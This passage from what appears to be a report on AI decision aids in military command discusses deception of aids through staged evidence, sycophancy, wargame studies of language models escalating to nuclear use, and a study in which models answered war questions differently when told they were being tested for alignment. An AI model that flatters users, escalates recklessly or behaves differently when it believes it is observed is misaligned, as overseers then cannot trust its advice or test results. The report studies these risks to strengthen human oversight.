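These were psychology students with no professional knowledge of the questions, so officers may resist better in their own field. On the other hand, the adviser sometimes had trouble keeping a false argument coherent, whereas an aid that has been deceived does not, because the staged evidence does support its conclusion. An attacker could also manipulate the explanation itself. *When AI Persuades* (2026) treats plausible justifications for wrong answers as an attack on the user, and argues that attackers rarely need to be correct if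 they sound reasonable.

### Agreement from the aid and from the staff

Language models often lean towards what the user already seems to believe, a tendency called sycophancy. Jones and colleagues list this agreeableness among the features that could make people trust a model for bad reasons. In the conversations they studied, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

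Suppose a commander is 60 per cent sure that an attack will come in the north, tells the aid this and asks for its assessment. The aid agrees 90 per cent of the time when the commander is right and 60 per cent of the time when the commander is wrong, partly because it has been told the commander's view. By Bayes' rule, its agreement should raise the commander's confidence only to 69 per cent. But a commander who believes the aid would agree with a wrong view just 10 per cent of the time will become 93 per cent sure.

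If a deceiver is reinforcing the commander's view, the planted reports and the aid's sycophancy will both bias the aid's answer toward that view. A commander can reduce the sycophancy by asking the aid where the attack will come without saying what they expect.

Officers also feel pressure to agree with one another. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same obviously wrong answer. Participants repeated that answer in about a third of the trials, but far less often if even one other person disagreed with the group. Military officers also have their rank and careers at stake, and one who objects may have to contradict the aid, several colleagues and the commander's theory.

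This pressure can make several reviewers no more likely than one to catch an error. If five officers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing that the tanks are fake, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will notice (1 − 0.7⁵). If four of them defer to whoever looked first, the chance falls to 30 per cent.

Even an officer who notices that the aid has been misled may not be free to reject its recommendation. Refusing might delay an operation that senior commanders want to start on time. Similar pressure reportedly led officials to ignore software alerts before the Minab strike. A right to refuse offers little protection if refusing requires a long justification while approving takes one click.

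### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Evidence from real operations is scarce. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published a study of US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven's image-recognition software reportedly arrived there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
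|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose more than threefold, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier death rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians instead of 79. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

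Other things changed besides Maven. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump removed a rule for parts of Somalia that had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Lower-ranking commanders also gained authority to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The rule change came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes some strikes under the looser rules. The records are also not entirely uniform, because the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, rather than Airwars, originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*.

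The study's most serious limit is that nobody outside the military knows which strikes used AI, so the study cannot show that Maven caused civilian deaths. It does weaken the claim that AI made targeting in Somalia safer, because the public record shows no reduction in harm. To judge human review, researchers would need to know how many of Maven's detections people rejected, and how many of those rejections were right.

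*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in Syria that shows what can go wrong. During the 2019 raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

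If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was concluding that its occupants were a threat. Human reviewers needed to supply information about who the occupants were, but the people watching had not seen the vehicle until the software found it.

Maven has since changed greatly, from software that finds vehicles in drone footage to a system that ranks targets and proposes weapons. Wood and colleagues caution that criticism of one military AI system does not always apply to another. But reviewers have more steps to check in the newer system, so they probably need separate information even more than before.

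### What Stanislav Petrov knew

People can sometimes overrule a machine even when they have only a few minutes. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when the early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon afterwards four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

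Petrov had other knowledge to weigh against the satellite warning, although he had no better view of the American missile fields than the satellites did. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because an attack with five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He knew the warning system was new and did not fully trust it. Soviet ground radar had also not detected any missiles, though it could not have seen them until they rose above the horizon.

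The small number of missiles was strong evidence against a real attack. Suppose the alarm alone had led Petrov to put the chance of a real attack at 50 per cent. If one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the probability of a real attack falls to about 4 per cent (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.5)). These figures are invented, but they show how a fact outside the machine's calculation can outweigh a high-confidence warning.

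Psychologists call such a situation a "broken leg" case, after an example by Paul Meehl. A formula may be very accurate at predicting whether a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Campagner and colleagues found that clinicians working with AI did better than either did alone in only three of the seven clinical studies. In the other four, the clinicians rejected the AI's right answers more often than they overruled its wrong ones, so they were not reliably recognising broken-leg cases.

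Human review is harder than Petrov's story can make it look. He is famous because he was right, but the crew of the Vincennes also went against what their system showed, and they shot down an airliner. Petrov relied mainly on how he expected the enemy to behave, and deceivers exploit that kind of belief. Sunlight caused his false alarm, but an enemy who knew his reasoning could have faked hundreds of launches instead of five, or begun a real attack with five.

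The radar was a different kind of check because anyone faking an attack would have had to deceive it separately from the satellites. An officer at the bridge might have a similar check, such as prisoners' reports that the enemy has only four tanks left in the area. If the screen showed six, the officer would have a reason to reject the aid's recommendation, as long as the count of four did not come from the same aid.

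## How should an aid show what a plan may lead to, near and far, soon and late?

A reviewer who spots the inflatable tanks has checked the evidence behind a recommendation. Approving a plan also means judging its effects, some of which appear far from the target or long afterward. Suppose the brigade's commander gives up on taking the bridge tonight and considers destroying it with an air strike, so that the six tanks on the far bank cannot cross and attack.

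Within the hour, what matters is whether the span falls. Over the next week, supply matters more. Enemy troops still hold a town on the brigade's side of the river, and ten trucks supply them across the bridge. Each truck carries 5 tonnes and makes three trips a day, which adds up to 150 tonnes. Without the bridge, a long detour allows only one trip a day, or 50 tonnes. If the garrison uses 75 tonnes a day and has 125 tonnes in store, it will run short after five days. (All these figures are invented.)

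The town's water main runs under the bridge, so the strike would also cut off the water. If nobody can repair the pipe while the fighting continues, families may drink from the river for months. The enemy government might also respond by destroying bridges elsewhere, bringing in an ally or walking out of peace talks. It could do so tomorrow or next year, hundreds of kilometres away.

| When | Where | What the commander needs to know | What helps to predict it |
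|---|---|---|---|
| Within the hour | The bridge | Will the span fall? | Weapon physics and drawings of the bridge |
| Within a week | Roads for 100 km around | When will the garrison run short? | A model of trucks, routes and stocks |
| Over months | The town | How many people will lose clean water, and for how long? | A model of the water network, repair times, health records |
| Days to years | The enemy capital and its allies | How will the enemy government respond? | Political judgement, forecasts, wargames |

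A single map at one time setting can show only a small part of what a plan may lead to. An officer who zooms in far enough to see the tanks cannot see the detour, and a picture of the next two hours leaves out the later shortage at the garrison. When Israeli researchers were preparing an experiment on battlefield displays, officers in early trials stayed zoomed in on nearby events and ignored the edges of the map, so the researchers had to add a task that forced them to zoom out (Brickner, Sheffer and colleagues, 2007, *Better Decision Making Through Representation and Reduction of Uncertainty*). *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* also called for more than a flat map at a fixed timescale.

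A single model would not work well either. A simulation that advances minute by minute needs 43,200 steps to cover a month, and its results would depend on guesses about a month of weather and troop movements. A model that advances month by month cannot show whether the tanks will cross before the bomb lands. Models of physical effects are also much better validated than models of how people will react.

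A plan can look sound on one scale and fail on another. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked Donovan, a planning tool running GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan seemed valid but ignored resource limits. The players noticed this 30 minutes into the game, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." In another exercise that month, about a Chinese cyber-attack, the students' policy proposals left out Taiwan, and the tool did not flag the omission.

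Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. They call their evidence anecdotal, and two exercises with one tool, now several generations old, are not enough to establish that conclusion. But the omissions are a good reason to give an aid a fixed list of distances and times to cover. If the aid has no estimate for the town's water, it should mark that row "not assessed" instead of leaving it out.

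### How far ahead can an aid predict?

A forecast for next month usually depends on a chain of predictions, such as that the aircraft will get through, the bomb will hit, the bridge span will fall and the trucks will take the detour. If a chain has ten predictions, and each is right 90 per cent of the time when all the earlier ones have held, the whole chain will hold only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). By the seventh prediction, at least one error is already more likely than not. For the whole chain to hold 90 per cent of the time, each prediction would have to be right about 99 per cent of the time.

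The 35 per cent is the chance that events follow the predicted path, which may differ from the chance of the final result. The garrison might run short for another reason, such as rain that washes out a road. Predictions can also depend on one another. If each of the ten is right 90 per cent of the time and all of them rely on the same map, they may be right or wrong together, and the whole chain could hold in up to 90 per cent of cases. An aid therefore has to record how its predictions depend on one another before it can estimate the chance of a distant outcome.

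AI has become very good at single predictions. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, asks AI models for the probability of future events and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up. The test's questions come from prediction markets and databases, including one on armed conflict, according to Epoch AI.

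Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024, while the AI models are now answering different ones. ForecastBench adjusts for the questions' difficulty, but the comparison is still partly an extrapolation. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is fair.

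The bigger limitation for a commander is that most forecasting questions are about what will happen, while a planner needs to know what will happen if the brigade destroys the bridge and what will happen if it doesn't. The brigade will do only one of these, so nobody can score the forecast for the plan that the commander rejected.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested how well several AI models could predict the course of the war with Iran. It used 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, all after the models' training data ended. At each moment, the models were given the news published up to then and asked questions such as whether Iran would disrupt shipping. Their answers were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political questions involving many actors. At first the models predicted that the war would be contained quickly, but they moved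 towards predicting a longer conflict as more news came in.

The day before the first strikes, the models gave different readings of the same news. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer was that the size of the American build-up had made it hard to back down. GPT-5.4's answer gave more weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks and treated the build-up as a way to put pressure on Iran. A commander who used only one of these models would not have been shown the other reading.

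The study may not have controlled dates perfectly. One quoted answer for 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's own timeline puts on 3 March. Li and colleagues also counted an event as not having happened if it had not occurred by the time of writing, sometimes little more than a week later. Still, the pattern fits the bridge example, where an aid can probably estimate when the garrison will run short better than it can predict how the enemy government will react.

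### How language models behave in wargames

Researchers have studied political reactions mainly by having language models play the leaders of countries. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4, in charge of invented nations. All five escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed with the details of the scenario, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

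More recent models still escalate. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

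| Share of games in which the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

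Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost all four against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. But the result suggests that a staff should ask an aid about the same plan with several time limits, because an aid that looks cautious when there is a month to act may not be cautious when there is only an hour.

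The models could usually predict one another's moves fairly well. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that goes up to 1,000. The worst errors came when a deadline was close. In one game, Claude was far ahead with two turns left and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. An aid's good record at predicting an opponent may therefore be least useful when the opponent has the most to lose.

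The models in these games were playing to win, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so the results do not show how often a language model would advise a real commander to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing advice. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations and asked each model to recommend an action from a list. In the scenarios about escalation, the models threatened to use nuclear weapons in up to 22 per cent of answers but chose to use them in less than 2 per cent.

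Jensen's and Payne's results seem to conflict because the two studies measure different things. Each of Jensen's scenarios was a single question, while Payne's models made repeated decisions against an opponent that kept escalating. A model with a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use at each of 20 independent decisions would choose it at least once in 33 per cent of games (1 − 0.98²⁰). A test of single recommendations can therefore make an aid look safer than it would be over a long crisis.

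Another study found that the models' behaviour changed as a simulated war went on. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models attacked civilian objects in some simulations. Their average score for tolerance of civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asks only once would not see this variation, so an aid should run each question several times and show how the answers varied. Consistent advice is not necessarily good advice, however. Gemini was the most consistent of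 the eight models on these questions, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

The models also chose a nuclear option more often when they advised North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 per cent). Some of this difference may reflect how the countries really behave. Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often if they reason in Japanese.

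### Checking predictions about war

None of these studies could show whether a recommendation was right. Jensen and colleagues did not set a correct answer, because experts disagree about such cases. Simulations that an aid might use to compare plans have the same problem, since somebody has to decide whether each simulated move succeeds.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much outcomes depend on this referee. The experiment replayed 378 actions from nine games in which a die decided whether each action succeeded. It kept the die rolls the same and had an AI referee set the number each roll had to reach. Rerunning the referee changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes when it could only adjust a number from a rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent when it could rule freely.

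Summary figures can hide changes in individual outcomes. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the reversals mostly cancelled out, so the total number of successes changed by only 8. An aid that reports "the plan succeeded in 60 per cent of simulations" could give nearly the same figure even when the reasons for success change. Running more simulations does not correct a wrong assumption. If the software is wrongly programmed to have the garrison surrender when supplies run short, the error will appear in all 10,000 runs.

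Models may also behave differently when they are told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the models, but with it, civilian casualties had the most influence on 12.

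That sentence was unusually blunt, and the study does not show that the models were trying to deceive anyone. But an armed force that announces a safety test to the aid may learn only how it behaves during safety tests. It would learn more by also asking the same questions in the form its staff normally use.

### Showing uncertainty on a screen

Since distant predictions are often wrong, the display has to show how much confidence each one deserves. Words alone convey this poorly. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent.

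Experiments have found similar confusion among the public. David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from climate reports in which "very likely" officially meant more than 90 per cent. Many took it to mean much less. Putting the number next to the phrase helped. An aid can do the same, provided its percentages are well calibrated.

A range is more informative than a single figure, but it can mislead when only two outcomes are realistic. Suppose the six tanks are equally likely to be all real or all inflatable. The average is three real tanks and the range is zero to six, but there is no chance that exactly three are real. Deception often creates this kind of uncertainty, because a report tends to be either genuine or false. The display should then show two futures, one in which six tanks attack and one in which none do.

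Drawing uncertainty on a map causes other problems. American hurricane forecasts use a cone that widens with time and should contain the storm's centre about two-thirds of the time. Many people think the widening cone shows the storm growing. In experiments by Ian Ruginski, Lace Padilla and colleagues, people made this mistake less often when they saw a set of possible tracks instead. But people who saw the tracks thought a place was in more danger if one happened to cross it. A commander could misread a forecast of enemy movements in the same ways, by thinking that a widening cone shows a growing force or that a gap between two tracks is safe.

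The Israeli experiment by Brickner and colleagues tested uncertainty displays on 16 officers, from captains to lieutenant colonels. They directed a company through six simulated missions in a town, using only a digital map. Eight officers saw special symbols that marked some information as uncertain, such as an enemy's location, identity or direction of movement. The other eight saw ordinary symbols. At each of 30 decision points, the officers chose among ready-made actions and could first spend time getting more information.

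The symbols made no overall difference. Officers who had them chose the best action 29 per cent of the time, and officers without them 31 per cent. With three actions to choose from, guessing would have been right about as often. Officers with the symbols did significantly better at seven of the 30 points and significantly worse at two. Chance would produce one or two such differences, so the symbols probably helped in some situations. At both points where they did worse, the symbols had been useless or misleading.

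Officers seemed to choose better when they got more information. They chose the best action 26 per cent of the time without extra information, 37 per cent with one extra source and 45 per cent with two. This difference could be due to chance, and the officers who asked for information may have differed from those who did not. Yet in 70 per cent of cases officers asked for no extra information. Those who had the symbols asked less often when a symbol was present (26 per cent) than when it was absent (44 per cent). They may have felt that the symbol had already dealt with the uncertainty. If so, a display should put the offer of a drone flight next to the uncertainty it could resolve.

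The officers liked the symbols anyway, which is a reason not to judge a display by its users' opinions. The experiment was small, and it dealt with uncertainty about the current situation rather than about events weeks later. Experience may also matter. Brickner and colleagues cite a study of US Marine Corps commanders in which showing uncertainty about the enemy's intentions made less experienced officers more likely to wait but did not affect experienced ones.

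### Late results and the wrong culprit

A commander can learn from a prediction only by finding out whether it came true. For the distant effects of a strike, this takes weeks or months, and by then many other decisions will have affected the result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem over a much shorter timescale. In their study, 26 people played a naval battle game, each commanding five aircraft for up to seven minutes. One AI adviser suggested how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and another suggested how many to send to attack the enemy's.

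The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser usually recommended sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, many players kept the same defence and delayed their attack instead, although the timing of the attack mattered less. Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser.

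That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. Parakh and Feigh inferred what players blamed from what they changed, and holding back attackers may have been a reasonable guess after a defeat. The screen also showed a running score, so feedback was not entirely delayed. No comparison group got immediate feedback on each decision. But if people struggle to find the cause of a defeat after seven minutes with two advisers, they will probably struggle more after a month with several models.

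A week after the bridge strike, the garrison might still have plenty of supplies. The bomb may have missed, the trucks may have found another route, or the garrison may have had more stored than the aid estimated. If the screen shows only that the plan failed, the staff might stop trusting the weapon model even though the error was in a report about the roads. The display should therefore keep every prediction in the chain, with its date and the model that made it, and mark each one right or wrong as results arrive.

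### Which conclusions depend on one source?

Keeping the chain visible also helps against manipulation. Suppose the case for the strike relies on two reports. Photographs show six tanks on the far bank, and engineers say a flood has made the ford upstream impassable. The staff think the photographs are 80 per cent likely to be genuine and the ford report 90 per cent likely to be true, and they consider the two doubts independent. If the tanks are real and can cross, they will attack tonight.

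The strike has a 90 per cent chance of bringing down the bridge. If both reports are true, it has the same chance of stopping an attack. Including the doubts about the reports lowers that chance to 65 per cent (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). If the weapon model passes on "90 per cent" without those doubts, every later estimate will be too confident.

An aid could recalculate each conclusion as if one report were false. Assume that, with the bridge down and the ford closed, the garrison has a 70 per cent chance of running short within a week, and that with the ford open it will not run short. The display might look like this:

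| If the brigade destroys the bridge | Both reports true | Doubts included | Photographs staged | Ford usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike stops a tank attack tonight | 90% | 65% | **0%** | **0%** |
| Garrison runs short within a week | 63% | 57% | 57% | **0%** |
| Town loses its water for months | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last two columns show the commander's risk. If the photographs are staged, there is no attack to stop, but the town still loses its water. If the ford is usable, the town loses its water and the strike achieves neither of its military aims. The commander can see at once that a drone flight over the ford may be more useful than another photograph of the tanks.

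To produce such a table, the software needs a record of which sources each estimate depends on, which a percentage alone does not provide. Suppose two later predictions are both certain to be right if the photographs are genuine and both wrong if they are staged. If the photographs are 80 per cent likely to be genuine, there is an 80 per cent chance that both predictions are right. Software given only the 80 per cent figure for each prediction might multiply the two and get 64 per cent. It could also make the opposite mistake and treat the predictions as independent confirmation of each other.

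Language models can drop a report's doubts when they summarize it. If one model writes "photographs appear to show six tanks", another may shorten this to "six tanks" before a third writes the plan. The programs should therefore pass on the link to the photographs as data, separately from the text, so that rewording can't remove it.

Testing one source at a time will miss a deception that involves several. If the defenders staged both the tanks and the radio traffic, removing the photographs will change little, because the intercept still supports the same conclusion. With 40 sources there are 780 pairs, too many for a person to check. The aid can instead group the sources by who could have falsified them and remove each group together. For example, one test would drop everything the defenders could have staged on the far bank. The table still cannot reveal a mistake in the model, such as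 a water main missing from its map.

### How much to put on the screen

A complete display would soon be unreadable. Estimating ten outcomes at four timescales for each of three plans gives 120 estimates, and recalculating them all with each of 20 sources left out in turn adds another 2,400. The Israeli officers worried that even a few extra symbols would clutter the map, and some suggested a layer they could switch on and off.

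A hidden layer is useful only if people open it, and those same officers passed up extra information in most of their decisions. An opponent who staged a photograph would also benefit if the doubt about it were on a page that nobody had time to read. So the first screen should show whatever could change the choice between plans. For the strike, it should show the two military aims, the town's water and the two reports that the aims depend on. The hidden layer can hold outcomes that are the same under every plan and sources that would not affect the decision if they were false.

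The aid should show disastrous outcomes on the first screen even when they are unlikely. If it hid every outcome with a probability below 5 per cent, it could hide a 2 per cent chance that the enemy government responds with nuclear weapons. That estimate may be little better than a guess, and the aid should display that warning beside the number. Because language models' answers about escalation are unstable, it should also show how much the estimate changed when the aid repeated the question.

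## Which designs and practices keep judgement reliable?

Even if a display puts every important doubt on the first screen, somebody still has to act on those doubts. Before the Minab strike, the software reportedly warned that its intelligence was old, and officials carried on. A headquarters therefore also needs habits and rules that make people check. Most of these checks take time, so the staff need a way to decide when one is worth the delay.

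### When to verify

Suppose 5 per cent of an aid's recommendations are wrong, a check catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones, and acting on a wrong one costs 100 units. The units can stand for lives, vehicles or hours, as long as the commander measures errors and delays in the same ones. On average the check saves 3 units (0.05 × 0.6 × 100), so it is worth a delay that costs less than 3. In general, the staff should check if:

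*p* × *c* × *L* > *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *c* the share of errors the check catches, *L* the loss from an error and *D* the loss from the delay. If the check also rejects sound advice, the left side falls by the resulting loss. For example, if it rejects 5 per cent of sound recommendations and each rejection means a loss of 10 units, the loss to subtract is about 0.5 units, which leaves 2.5.

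Deception changes *p*, the share of recommendations that are wrong, and may also change *c*, the share of those errors that a check catches. Suppose the enemy has manipulated the aid's inputs and half of its recommendations are wrong. A drone that the enemy cannot influence still catches 60 per cent of the errors. Rereading the aid's own evidence catches 60 per cent of ordinary errors but only 5 per cent of those caused by the enemy's deception.

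| Chance that the enemy has manipulated the inputs | Recommendations that are wrong | Units saved by rereading the evidence | Units saved by the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 2.95 | 5.70 |
| 30% | 18.5% | 2.85 | 11.10 |
| 50% | 27.5% | 2.75 | 16.50 |

As deception becomes more likely, the drone flight becomes much more valuable and rereading becomes slightly less valuable. If waiting for the drone means a loss of 6 units, the flight is not worthwhile when ordinary error is the only risk, but it becomes worthwhile once the chance of manipulation exceeds about 11 per cent.

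The harm an error would do matters just as much. If a wrong strike would kill civilians and the commander rates that harm at 1,000 units, the same check is worth 30 units even with no enemy interference. A single threshold for the whole headquarters would be a mistake, because moving a drone and bombing a building have very different values of *L*.

### A second assessment from separate sources

The table also provides the main argument for getting a second assessment from sources the enemy would have to falsify separately. This is probably the best protection against manipulation, and it protects against ordinary error too. The evidence for it comes from arithmetic and historical cases, such as the webcams at Odesa that exposed the false warship positions. There seems to be no controlled trial of the practice in a headquarters.

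A separate two-hour drone flight to check each target would take 680 flying hours a day at the pace of the Iran campaign, which was about 340 targets a day. That would keep about 28 drones in the air around the clock. Few forces could spare them, so staff have to save such checks for decisions where an error would do serious harm and the enemy could have staged the evidence.

A second analyst or AI model costs less than a second team with its own sensors, but it adds little if it reads the same reports as the aid, because it will tend to make the same errors. The second team should work from raw data collected by its own sensors and reach a conclusion before it sees the aid's.

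### Writing down an answer first

An officer who records a judgement before seeing the aid's advice has something to compare it with. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI's help. *Who Goes First?* (2022) had eight of them record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while the other eleven saw the AI's straight away. These are the results for the findings on which experts seldom disagree:

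| | Own diagnosis first | AI's diagnosis shown at once |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 94% | 96% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 66% | 62% |

With so few participants, these differences could easily be due to chance. If they are real, answering before seeing the AI's advice improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The AI in the experiment was wrong about 6 per cent of the time, so under ordinary conditions the practice would have slightly reduced accuracy. It is better seen as a precaution against an enemy feeding the aid false information.

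The extra step took no more time, as both groups averaged a little over three minutes an image. But the radiologists who answered first changed only 5 per cent of their diagnoses when the AI disagreed, so they probably rejected some good advice.

In other settings, people who have their own answer still move it a long way towards the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical professionals doing pathology work gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own independent one. Equal weight is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the person, but far too much if someone has corrupted the AI. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, but this could also lead them to ignore it when it is right.

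Having the officer write down an answer before seeing the aid's does little against a deception that fools both, because the two answers will agree. Headquarters can still use the written answers afterwards to work out how often the officer and the aid are each right, and how often they are both wrong on the same question.

### Forcing a pause or a reason

Designers can also add interface features that slow people down, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

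In the best-known test of this with AI advice, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw the advice with an explanation, while others had to take an extra step, such as waiting for the advice or giving their own answer first.

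| | Advice with explanation | Advice with a forced step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forced steps reduced bad decisions without lowering overall accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people given a forced step still did much worse than people who had no AI. They also found the system more complex than people who got only an explanation did.

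Forced steps do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forced step failed to reduce the AI's influence on them, particularly among those who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. This failure deserves some weight because predicting a patient's behaviour is more like predicting an enemy's than choosing an ingredient is.

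Users may also ask for the pauses to be removed. In *When Friction Helps* (2026), people played a blockchain game with and without a step in which they confirmed each move. They won 21.2 per cent of games with the step and 9.5 per cent without it, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Yet they preferred playing without the step and thought they played better without it. The players had no AI adviser, so this shows only that a pause can help. But a headquarters that chooses an interface by asking its officers which they prefer could reject the better one.

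Pausing for 30 seconds on each of 340 targets would take almost three hours a day. That is feasible, but an officer who clicks "confirm" 340 times will probably stop thinking about it. It would be better to require a written reason for a few high-stakes decisions. The question an officer is asked matters more than the pause for detecting manipulation. Asking "What would real tanks have left behind that decoys would not?" might help the officer spot inflatable tanks, but asking "Are you sure?" will not.

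### DARPA's work on friction

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, has paid for work on an aid that automatically determines when to slow people down. DARPA's *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* (FACT) describes the programme of the same name, which is motivated by the worry that companies make chatbots so easy to use that people accept the answers uncritically. A FACT system would detect when the user's assumptions differ from the machine's, and ask something like "Here are my (the machine's) assumptions; are they valid?"

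FACT researchers have published results, but none from tests with commanders. In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find contradictory beliefs within a team and ask a question that sends the members back to the evidence. People seldom do this unprompted. In recordings of 500 groups solving a logic puzzle, members asked only three or four probing questions per group. The model produced better questions than models trained by rival methods. But the tests used recorded and simulated conversations, so they do not show that a team would decide better with the model's help.

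*Better Slow than Sorry* (2025), another FACT project, evaluated friction by measures such as user satisfaction and task success. Satisfaction is a questionable measure here, because the blockchain players very much liked the version in which they lost more often.

The result most relevant to deception comes from the board game Diplomacy. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a lie detector on top of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program. For each proposal, it calculates three things:

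- how much the target would gain if the proposer kept the promise (the bait)
- how much the target would lose if the proposer broke it (the switch)
- how much the proposer would gain if the target fell for it (the edge)

Suppose a local man offers to guide the brigade across a ford. If the offer is a trap, the bait is the chance to attack the bridge from behind. The switch is that the column gets stuck in the river under fire, and the edge is the advantage this gives the defenders.

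In a test on 1,000 messages that contained 80 lies, the detector flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. A small language model given the board and the message flagged about 456, of which 44 were lies. An officer would have time to investigate all of the detector's warnings, but would soon learn to ignore the language model's because most of them were false alarms.

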